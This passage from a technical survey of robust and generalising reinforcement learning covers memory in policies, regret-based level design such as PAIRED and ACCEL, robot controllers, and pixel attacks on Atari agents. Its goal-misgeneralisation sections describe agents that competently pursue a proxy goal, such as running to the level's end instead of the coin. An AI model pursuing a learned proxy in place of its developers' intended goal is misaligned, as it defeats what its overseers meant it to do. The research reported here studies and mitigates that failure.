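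A smaller case shows what memory is worth. Suppose there are three labels and the agent's beliefs in them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it always repeats its top guess, it fails forever 40% of the time. A random policy without memory has to use the same probabilities $\pi_y$ for every guess. Finding label $y$ then takes $1/\pi_y$ guesses on average, so the overall average is $\sum_y p_y/\pi_y$, where $p_y$ is the belief in $y$. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best choice makes $\pi_y$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. Here that means guessing the labels 47%, 33% and 19% of the time, and the average is

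$$\big(\sqrt{0.6}+\sqrt{0.3}+\sqrt{0.1}\big)^2\approx 2.7 .$$

An agent without memory that guesses each label with probability equal to its belief needs 3 guesses on average, the same as if it guessed uniformly. An agent with memory can try the labels from most to least likely, which takes $0.6\times1+0.3\times2+0.1\times3=1.5$ guesses on average.

| Policy | Memory | Average guesses | Guesses for the worst label |
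|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the top guess | No | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Random, square-root rule | No | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Random, equal chances | No | 3 | 3 |
| In order of belief | Yes | 1.5 | 3 |
| Random order, no repeats | Yes | 2 | 2 |

A designer who wants the best worst case ignores the beliefs. The best policy without memory guesses each label with equal probability and takes 3 guesses on average, whichever label is correct. A policy with memory can reduce this to 2 by trying the labels in a random order, whereas any fixed order leaves some label until the third guess. Memory therefore helps under both criteria, separately from the choice of criterion, so an experiment that compares a robust policy without memory to an average-case policy with memory changes two things at once. In this game, the policy that guesses in order of belief has the same worst case as the best memoryless policy,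 although it was not chosen for its worst case, and takes half as many guesses when averaged over the beliefs.

### Dynamics that change during the episode

The figure of 2 guesses assumes that the label stays the same, an assumption the usual robust formulation doesn't make. According to *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Iyengar distinguished two versions in 2005. In the static version, the dynamics are the same whenever a given state and action recur, while in the dynamic version they may differ each time. Iyengar analysed the dynamic version because finding the best policy for the static one is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

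Suppose nature can move the label before each guess, knowing the agent's policy and its past guesses. Trying the labels in a random order without repeats now fails, because after a wrong guess nature can move the label to the one just ruled out. The best the agent can do is guess with equal chances every time, which takes 3 guesses, so memory is worthless. For a policy without memory nothing has changed, since equal chances took 3 guesses with a fixed label too. This agrees with Iyengar's result that nature gains nothing from changing the dynamics when the policy has no memory. (If nature can also decide separately whether each guess is right, as Iyengar's model allows, it can make every guess wrong.)

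A lower bound on performance calculated for changing dynamics still holds when the environment stays fixed, but it can be needlessly low because it leaves out the benefit of memory.

Once nature has to choose a single environment and keep it, even the worst-case objective can require memory. Grand-Clément proves this with an uncertainty set of only two members, where the best later decisions depend on what happened at the first step. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very simple case from control engineering:

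$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a=1.1\ \text{or}\ -1.1 .$$

The controller chooses $u_t$ to keep $x$ near zero without knowing the sign of $a$. The rule $u_t=kx_t$ works for $a=1.1$ only if $k$ is between −2.1 and −0.1, and for $a=-1.1$ only if $k$ is between 0.1 and 2.1, so no $k$ works for both. But the rule $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$ works for both. Without control, $x$ grows by a factor of $a^2=1.21$ over two steps whichever sign $a$ has, so the controller can use the previous state to decide which way to push, without identifying $a$. Without memory, the average and worst-case costs over the two systems are both infinite, so switching from one criterion to the other would not have helped.

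One can also combine memory with worst-case training. The method in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) trains a policy with limited memory against the worst of many possible environments. On a benchmark with more than a hundred thousand environments, picking the training environment at random instead gave significantly worse results, and they fluctuated a lot during training.

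### The cost of finding out

A wrong guess in the label game loses one point, but in other tasks the action that reveals the environment can lose far more. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, the agent can "stay", which always earns 0, or "switch", which earns 1 per step in most environments and loses $c$ per step in the rest. Suppose "switch" is good in 99% of environments, $c=200$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Always switching is then optimal in 99% of environments, but its mean return is −10.1, which is worse than choosing at random (−5.05). The best policy without memory always stays and gets 0. With memory, the agent can switch once and continue only if it earns 1. This raises the mean return to $0.99\times10-0.01\times200=7.9$, but the agent still loses 200 in 1% of environments, so a designer who cares about the worst case would have it always stay, even with memory.

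*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies a milder form of this trade-off in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's actions. In its simplest example, the agent chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The record shows that one machine pays out half the time and contains nothing about the other. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays the familiar machine. An agent with memory that is trained for average performance briefly tries the unknown machine, because it loses a little if that machine is worse and gains a lot if that machine is better.

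Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this to simulated robots. It fits 100 models to the record, trains a policy with memory for its average return over them, and uses no penalty for uncertainty. Because Ni, Derman and colleagues also tried removing the memory and adding a penalty, their results separate the two choices better than most:

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Without memory | Moderate penalty | Heavy penalty |
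|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, D4RL benchmark | 80.1 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 57.4 |
| Walking, NeoRL benchmark | 64.7 | 66.8 | 59.8 | 42.5 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 12.0 |

Memory was essential in the mazes but made little difference to walking, and heavy pessimism hurt performance everywhere. However, the best pessimistic methods from other groups averaged 83.6 and 73.3 on the two walking benchmarks, beating NEUBAY on both. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor or moderately varied behaviour, but on only 3 of the 15 with decent behaviour and little variety. This makes sense because there is less to gain from trying something else when the recorded behaviour is already decent.

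### LEEP: randomness where the agent is unsure

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, has no memory and aims for the best random policy instead, so in the label game it could reach 2.7 guesses but not 1.5. Making an agent act more randomly everywhere is not enough, because it should be random only where it is unsure what to do. Suppose a maze has ten junctions in a row, each with a left and a right branch, and the exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. Any other end leads back to the start. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the first junction and then keeps to the same side, so half its attempts succeed. If it also takes the wrong branch 10% of the time at each of the other nine junctions, only 19% succeed.

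LEEP uses disagreement between several policies to tell these situations apart. It trains four policies with PPO, each on its own random sample of the training levels, drawn with replacement. In each state, it takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescales the results to sum to one. If three policies give "left" a probability of one and the fourth gives "right" a probability of one, the combined policy chooses each half the time, whereas a plain average would choose "left" three times out of four. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combined one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the four do well on their own samples and one policy can imitate them all closely, that policy does well on average over the samples.

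Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games where earlier work had found large generalisation gaps. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it only matched PPO, though its results varied less between runs. With just 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained random policy. LEEP avoided this. Training several policies without the penalty gave part of the improvement, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more policies. Because they chose games with large gaps, the results don't establish how much LEEP would help on the other twelve Procgen games.

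### What reusing levels does to the dynamics

An agent trained on 50 levels can memorise them. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that reusing levels also changes the dynamics the agent experiences. Suppose an enemy in a platform game turns left or right at random. In their model, a stored level fixes all such outcomes in advance, so the same sequence of key presses always has the same result. During training, the enemy's next move depends on the level and every key the agent has pressed so far, but in a new level it is unpredictable again. The dynamics therefore differ between training and test even though nobody has altered the game. This difference shrinks as the number of training levels grows, because averaging over all the levels the game could generate recovers the true probabilities.

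Memory can do harm here, because the episode history that an agent may need to infer something it can't see can also reveal which training level it is in. The agent may recognise the level from its background, or because it is the only one with two enemies before the first platform. It can then "speed-run" the level, for example by taking a running jump because it knows that there is nothing dangerous where it will land.

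Bertran and colleagues trained agents with memory on 500 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They compared these with an agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels:

| Training | The 500 training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| Penalty on large network weights | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| Same penalty, parts of the image masked | 9.36 | 7.99 |
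| IAPE | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The agent with unlimited levels scored worst on the 500 training levels and best on new ones. When it succeeded on a training level, it took 4.65 frames longer than the baseline on average, in episodes of about 45 to 50 frames. On new levels the difference was only 1.51 frames. This is consistent with the baseline having learned to speed-run, although the differences varied widely between levels.

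IAPE divides the training levels into groups and trains a separate policy for each group on top of a shared memory. The agent plays every level with the average of these policies, so a trick that works in only one group has little influence on its behaviour. On new levels, this closed about half the gap between the baseline and the agent trained on unlimited levels. Results on new levels were worse when each group's own policy played that group's levels during training.

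They also bound the expected gap between training and test returns by $\sqrt{2C^2I/n}$, where $C$ is the range of possible returns, $n$ is the number of levels and $I$ is the information the policy contains about which levels it trained on. For CoinRun, with $C=10$ and $n=500$, the bound is below one point only if $I$ is under about 3.6 bits. A neural network can store far more, so the theorem explains why memorising levels is risky but can't predict the size of the gap.

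### Robust and adaptive policies on robots

Robot simulators can largely prevent this kind of memorisation by randomising the physics for every episode. The policy may still encounter physics outside the range it trained on, and its estimate of the environment can then be badly wrong. In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) built a controller for a four-legged robot that adapts to familiar physics and falls back on robust behaviour when the physics is unfamiliar.

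GRAM starts from an existing method of adaptation. During training the simulator reveals the friction, load and motor strength, and a network compresses them into eight numbers, $z$, which the policy receives as an input. A second network then learns to estimate $z$ from the last 16 time steps, about a third of a second, because the real robot doesn't know its own physics. GRAM makes this second network produce several estimates, with mean $\hat\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$, and gives the policy

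$$\hat z=\alpha\,\hat\mu,\qquad \alpha=e^{-\beta\max(\sigma^2-\delta,\,0)} .$$

When the estimates agree, $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy adapts. When they disagree much more than they did in familiar environments, $\alpha$ and $\hat z$ both approach 0. Queeney and colleagues reserve $z=0$ for robust behaviour, which they train as in RARL, with an opponent that pushes the robot.

They trained every policy on flat ground with up to 3 kg of extra load. The moderate tests included 6 kg of extra load and a 5-degree slope, and the hard ones 9 kg and a 10-degree slope. The simulated returns, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

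| Policy | Training range | Moderate tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Adaptive | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Robust | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM without the fallback | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The adaptive policy did hardly better than plain domain randomisation, so training against pushes mattered much more here than adaptation did. That training also accounts for most of GRAM's advantage, since GRAM without the fallback (the last row) scored nearly as well. The ranking also depends on the training range. When Queeney and colleagues included loads of up to 9 kg in training, the adaptive policy became the best at carrying 9 kg and the robust policy was too cautious.

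On a real robot, each policy had five trials in each of three hard settings: a 9 kg load, a slippery surface, and a ramp leading onto foam. GRAM succeeded in all 15 trials, the robust policy in 12 and the adaptive policy in 2. The adaptive policy clearly failed, and many of its falls came when the surface changed mid-trial. GRAM's lead over the robust policy is less certain, because if the two were equally reliable, all three failures would still be the robust policy's about one time in nine. In four easier settings every trial succeeded, but the adaptive policy was the slowest on average, taking 9.4 seconds to cover six metres, compared with 8.7 for the robust policy and 8.2 for GRAM. It was slowest even on the unmodified robot, probably because a real robot always differs somewhat from its simulator.

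More recent robot experiments mostly compare adaptation with no adaptation. In *VIRAL* (2025), humanoid policies that used history consistently outperformed one that used only the current observation. The robot dog in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) identified changes to its body within half a second and adjusted its gait, but the paper compared it with a policy for the unmodified robot, not a robust one. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) trains the policy further when the physics falls outside the training range, so the generalisation is no longer zero-shot.

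Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained policies of differing robustness for a four-legged robot and selected among them during deployment. Each policy was trained to maximise average return while keeping its CVaR, the average return over the worst 5%, 25% or some other fraction of episodes, above a floor. In eight simulated test environments, no fraction was best everywhere. The most cautious policy did best with pushes, rough ground, delayed commands and drifting sensors, while plain PPO did best on a slope and with altered motor settings. On the real robot, a selection rule tried three policies repeatedly and increasingly favoured those that received more reward. On flat ground and on a ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes.

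More worryingly, on artificial grass with soft cones hidden under it, the selection rule rejected the safest policy. The most cautious policy kept the robot on its feet in 85% of trials, compared with 60% for the 25% policy and 55% for PPO. But it earned slightly less reward per second, so the rule chose almost evenly between the other two. With that split, the robot would stay on its feet only about 58% of the time. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their rule uses the training reward and doesn't account for the risk of failure.

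## Choosing training levels by regret, and agents that learn the wrong goal

In most of the experiments so far, engineers fixed a range of environments and the agent trained on samples from it. A program can instead search for environments where the agent still does badly and train it in them. This extends worst-case training from pushes and friction to whole levels, such as maze layouts. However, some levels are impossible. An agent that does well at nearly every training level may also have learned the wrong goal.

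### Impossible mazes

Suppose a program designs mazes and earns a reward when the agent's return is low. The easiest way to do this is to wall off the goal. Every policy then scores the same, as with the infinitely heavy cart, and the agent gets no reward to learn from. Limiting the opponent's force solved this problem for the cart, but mazes have no such simple limit, because one extra wall can make a difficult maze impossible.

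In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. Their program stored the levels with the lowest returns and trained the agent on them. For most of the training mixtures they tried, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with at most about 18% of randomly generated ones. The agents performed poorly on every kind of level, including the ordinary ones that other methods mastered.

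The criterion can also choose badly when learning is not the problem, as in the delivery robot example. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which the criterion prefers a policy that scores 0 on both of two levels to one that scores 100 on one level and −1 on the other. Minimax regret prefers the second policy.

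### PAIRED: two agents and a level designer

Dennis and colleagues therefore reward the program for the agent's regret. An impossible maze gives the program no reward, because the agent's return and the best attainable return are both zero. They call the general task unsupervised environment design, in which developers supply an environment with free parameters and a program turns it into a stream of useful training levels.

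Nobody knows the best attainable return in a maze that a program has just built, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. One neural network, the level designer, builds the maze. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to train. The antagonist plays the same maze and shares the level designer's reward. Both agents play several episodes, and the estimated regret at level $\theta$ is

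$$\widehat G(\theta)=\max_i U^{A}_i(\theta)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}U^{P}_j(\theta),$$

where $U^A_i$ and $U^P_j$ are the antagonist's and protagonist's returns in single episodes. The level designer and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

The estimate also favours levels of suitable difficulty. An agent that reaches the goal after $M$ of the $T$ allowed steps earns $1-0.9M/T$. With $T=250$, a maze that the protagonist cannot solve has an estimated regret of 0.91 if the antagonist solves it in 25 steps, and 0.46 if the antagonist needs 150. The level designer therefore earns the most by building the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the level designer has to build a slightly harder one.

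In the experiments, the level designer placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The agents saw only the 5 by 5 squares around them. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonist on levels drawn by hand. On simple ones most methods did well, but two difficult ones, the "Labyrinth" and the "Maze", separated them:

| Training | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
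|---|---|---|
| Random placement of walls | 0% | 0% |
| Levels that minimise return | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Each figure is rather uncertain because it comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents. PAIRED also failed more often than it succeeded. But the failure of random placement is still informative. Scattered walls very rarely form long corridors so, as with Hamed and colleagues' broad ranges, including the test environments in the training range did little good when the agent hardly ever trained in anything like them. Dennis and colleagues had tuned the methods on five other levels, including a different maze and a different labyrinth, so the kinds of level in the tests were not entirely new.

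They also ran PAIRED on the hopper, where the level designer chose extra torques on the joints. When these torques could be as strong as the hopper's own, an opponent that minimised return drove the hopper's reward to zero. PAIRED kept the task feasible, and its hopper coped better with changed mass and friction. Pinto and colleagues would have used a tighter bound on the opponent. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of bound matters less with regret, but not whether regret works better than minimising return under a well-chosen bound.

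### What the regret guarantee assumes

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED finds a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the protagonist cannot do better by changing its policy, and the antagonist and level designer cannot do better even by changing theirs together. Those two can then be treated as a single opponent in a zero-sum game, and the result follows from the standard theorem for such games. Training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium. If the antagonist and level designer fail to coordinate, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee when the antagonist performs poorly.

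A further theorem gives conditions under which minimax regret leads to success. Suppose every success scores between 75 and 100, every failure scores 0, and some policy succeeds at every level where success is possible. That policy's regret is at most 25. A policy that fails at a solvable level has a regret of at least 75 there, so it can't minimise maximum regret. In general, the gap between success and failure scores must be larger than the spread of scores within either group.

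Average return lacks this property. Suppose policy A scores 75 at each of five levels, while five other policies each score 100 at four levels and 0 at the remaining one, which is different for each policy. With equal weights, each of the others averages 80 and A averages 75. No other choice of weights makes A the best policy, because at least one of the other five always averages 80 or more.

The theorem assumes that each policy either always succeeds or always fails at a given level. Suppose instead that an agent picks one of the five risky policies at random in each episode. Its expected return is 80 at every level, so its expected regret is 20, less than A's 25. Under minimax expected regret, this agent ranks above A even though the agent fails in one episode out of five. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that at equilibrium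 the agent can solve every solvable level, but this guarantee depends on the conditions on the rewards.

### Estimating regret

If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, PAIRED estimates its regret as zero, just as it does for an impossible maze. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises PAIRED for approximating regret badly when the antagonist gets no learning signal. Another method, FARR, trains a new policy to solve each candidate level, which takes a lot of computation when a level is slow to learn.

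Many later methods have no antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own record. One common estimate takes the highest return the agent has achieved at a level and subtracts the return it currently predicts. Another averages the amounts by which events turned out better than predicted. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested both on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. The first estimate rose slightly with the agent's success rate. The second was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered scored as highly as those it could still learn from. Much of the training therefore took place on levels from which the agent could learn nothing more.

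They replaced regret with "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts in which the agent solves the level. A level solved half the time scores 0.25, while one solved 95% of the time scores about 0.05. To compare methods, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels, then retested each agent on the levels where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first test would not affect its final score. This is close to CVaR over levels. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success over the whole sample, but training on learnable levels gave clearly better results on the worst ones.

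Rutherford and colleagues' results support the idea of training on high-regret levels. When they supplied only solvable levels and scored each by the agent's failure rate, which is close to true regret, the results matched those from choosing levels by learnability. The same score worked poorly when unsolvable levels were included. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability, because computing exact regret requires the optimal policy. But learnability in this form applies only to tasks that end in success or failure.

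### Regret that no training can remove

Choosing levels by regret can stop an agent from learning even when the regret is measured accurately. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, combine ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones whose goal is at the left or right end, where the agent cannot see it. In a T-maze, the agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. It can only guess, so it earns 0 on average and its regret is 1. In an ordinary maze, the agent earns at most 0.9, so its regret cannot exceed 0.9 even if it never finds the goal. A level designer that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The agent can satisfy minimax regret without learning to solve an ordinary maze.

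Their lever game shows how large the effect can be. The agent pulls one of 64 levers and gets 1 if it is the correct one and −1 otherwise. The agent sees which lever is correct in some levels but not in others, and all rewards are ten times as large in the levels where it doesn't. Guessing in those levels has an expected return of about −9.7, while the best attainable return is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the correct lever is visible, even the worst policy has a regret of only 2. Regret-based training concentrated on the levels where the correct lever was hidden, and the agent failed to learn to pull the correct lever when it was shown.

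Their remedy, ReMiDi, begins with ordinary regret-based training. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise at the levels chosen so far, removes levels the agent cannot tell apart from them, and repeats this on the rest. Beukman and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, each round preserves the original guarantee and never raises the largest regret among the remaining levels. ReMiDi solved the visible lever levels perfectly. In a similar test on the half-cheetah, it scored 321 against −19 for regret-based training. However, using it requires knowing which observations each level can produce, which is rarely practical outside small simulations.

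Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to show the problem, and they say the problem has not mattered much on earlier benchmarks. One reason is that inaccurate regret estimates don't reliably pick out the levels with irreducible regret. More accurate estimates could therefore make the problem more common.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

An agent that stays competent in a new environment can still fail by pursuing the wrong goal. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, occurs when the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in the new environment. The best-known case uses CoinRun, the platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random,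 the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level.

The training score cannot distinguish an agent that runs to the end from one that goes for the coin, because both earn the same reward in training. Robustness to changed dynamics would not help either, because if engineers vary the gravity or push the agent while the coin stays at the end, the agent learns to reach the end under many conditions.

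Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalise the problem by comparing the intended reward $R$ with a proxy, which rewards a goal that merely coincides with the intended one. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for $R$. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best return under $R$ by more than $C$. In CoinRun, a level with the coin at the end is non-distinguishing, and most others are distinguishing. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, and assume all returns lie between 0 and 1.

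Their first theorem concerns training for average return. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls short of the best intended return there by more than $\beta C$. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing at non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 at the others, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average in training. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, $C=0.8$ and every deployment level is distinguishing, a policy can lose at most 0.01 in training and still lose more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem shows that training could end with such a policy, but not that it will.

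The second theorem covers minimax expected regret. If the agent can observe the whole level, one policy can be optimal at every level, so the conflict between criteria that the delivery robot faced does not arise and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum then satisfies

$$J_R(\pi;\Lambda)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}J_R(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon$$

for every distribution $\Lambda$ over the levels, where $J_R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average return under the intended reward. The converse also holds: a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average for every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest worst-case regret. For this kind of regret, then, robustness and generalisation to every possible mixture of levels are the same property.

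The second theorem is much more demanding than the first, because it requires an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at the worst level rather than on average. Average-return training can also rule out the wrong goal if its error is small enough. A policy that loses more than $C$ at every distinguishing level loses more than $\alpha C$ on average, so training to within $\alpha C$ of the optimum would rule it out. In the example, this means an error below 0.008. How much regret-based training helps in practice therefore depends on whether it can find and use the rare levels.

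### Cheese, dishes, keys and chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with three tasks in which the mouse can observe the whole maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which ordinary domain randomisation began to produce the intended behaviour.

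| Task | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the third task, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest takes one key to open. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

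Below these shares, the agents still did well on the usual levels. On the distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or gathered more keys than they could use. They could still find their way through unfamiliar mazes, so their competence had generalised but the intended behaviour had not.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritised level replay samples new levels, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiment, these edits could copy and vary a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one. The researchers ran both regret-based methods with two estimates of regret. For the practical estimate, they treated the best return so far at a level as the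 best attainable. They also calculated the best attainable return exactly, which is feasible only because the mazes are small.

When 1% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner, every regret-based method learned to go to the cheese, while domain randomisation still learned to go to the corner. ACCEL with exact regret learned the intended goal in all three tasks whenever the share of levels that distinguish it from the wrong goal was above zero. At a share of one in 100,000, the reported settings imply that ACCEL sampled only about 16 such levels in each of the two cheese tasks, so storing and copying those few evidently gave it enough practice.

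Training for longer with domain randomisation helped less. On the dish task with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained this way gradually learned the intended goal after more than 200 million steps, as the $\alpha C$ argument would suggest. But when distinguishing levels were rarer, agents trained for even 1.5 billion steps did worse than those trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

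The size of the advantage depends on the task's design. The dish appeared in six channels of the mouse's input and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn from. When both had one channel, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly resistant to the wrong goal, even when levels that distinguished the two goals were rare.

### Where regret-based training still failed

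Every regret-based method except ACCEL with exact regret also learned the wrong goal when the share of distinguishing levels was low enough. Level replay with the practical estimate was the least reliable. Some agents that did well overall still failed to collect the cheese in certain squares of the maze.

The clearest failure came in the keys task, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The mouse is less likely to get a high return by luck on levels with many keys and few chests. If it has never done well on such a level, its best return so far is low, and so is the estimated regret, although the true regret may be large. ACCEL then fills its store with copies of the wrong levels. The failure disappeared with the exact estimate, which suggests that the practical estimate caused it.

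Learnability might have a similar weakness. A mouse that always goes to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so $p=0$ and learnability is zero at the levels that would correct this habit, even though true regret there is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, level replay and the main version of ACCEL had none to choose from and learned the wrong goal. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere still learned the intended goal, with either estimate of regret. A worst-case criterion can therefore correct a wrong goal only if training can produce levels that distinguish the two goals. This required a simulator in which the cheese could move, but nobody had to identify those levels in advance or know what the wrong goal would be.

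Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning by Ngo and colleagues that making an agent's abilities more robust without correcting its goal could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Abdel Sadek's team hopes that more capable systems will also be better at finding the levels that expose a wrong goal.

That hope depends on the reward being correct at those rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but in practice it may not be. Suppose the developers had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner because they always pictured the cheese there. A mouse that went to the corner and ignored the cheese would then have zero regret at every level, however the levels were chosen. Likewise, if the reward doesn't account for harm, an agent can exceed its cost budget at every level and still have zero regret.

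## Atari agents tested under changes they were not trained for

An agent with the right goal and a correct reward can still fail when it is deployed and meets a kind of change that was missing from its training. Experiments on Atari games show that preparing for one disturbance may help little with another. When the whole screen became slightly brighter, performance collapsed for agents trained to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the picture, but ordinary agents were barely affected. In games with random disturbances, agents trained with the disturbances often scored lower than agents trained without them.

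### Training against altered pixels

Many Atari agents choose their actions from the raw pixels on the screen. Someone who can alter those pixels, by amounts too small for a person to see, can make an ordinary agent lose almost every point. The usual defence assumes that no pixel changes by more than a small limit, and trains the agent to choose the same action for every picture within that limit. One such method, SA-DDQN, adds a penalty to the training objective. If $B(s)$ contains every permitted version of the picture $s$, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest estimated value $Q$ for $s$ itself, the penalty is

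$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

This term is positive if any permitted picture gives another action a higher estimated value than $a^*$, and it stops falling once the value of $a^*$ is at least $c$ above that of every other action in all permitted pictures. Another method, RADIAL, calculates how much the estimated values could change under permitted changes to the picture and penalises actions whose ranges of possible values overlap.

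Against the disturbance it assumes, this training works. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) gives scores for Pong, where 21 is a perfect win and −21 a total loss. The robust agents trained against changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range:

| Agent | No attack | Limit 1/255 | Limit 3/255 | Limit 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 |
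| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.4 | −21.0 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 16.8 | −21.0 |

SA-DQN is closely related to SA-DDQN, and CAR-DQN is the paper's own method. Both score perfectly at the limit they trained with but lose every point at five times that limit. A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), reports that CAR-DQN also copes with larger changes in the more complex games BankHeist and RoadRunner, where this version of SA-DQN does not.

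### Brightness, blur and a slight tilt

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tried changes that nobody had computed to mislead a particular agent. They were brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a rotation of 1.4 to 5 degrees, a shift of one or two pixels, and a slight change of perspective. The measure of harm is the impact,

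$$\mathcal I=\frac{\text{score without the change}-\text{score with it}}{\text{score without the change}-\text{lowest possible score}},$$

which is 0 if the change does nothing and 1 if the agent collapses completely. A drop from 21 to −19.4 in Pong is an impact of 40.4/42, or 0.96. For ordinary agents, averaged over ten runs, the impacts were:

| Game | Computed perturbation | Range over the six natural changes |
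|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 |
| JamesBond | 0.45 | 0.64–0.91 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Riverraid | 0.93 | 0.80–0.97 |
| TimePilot | 0.57 | 0.58–0.66 |

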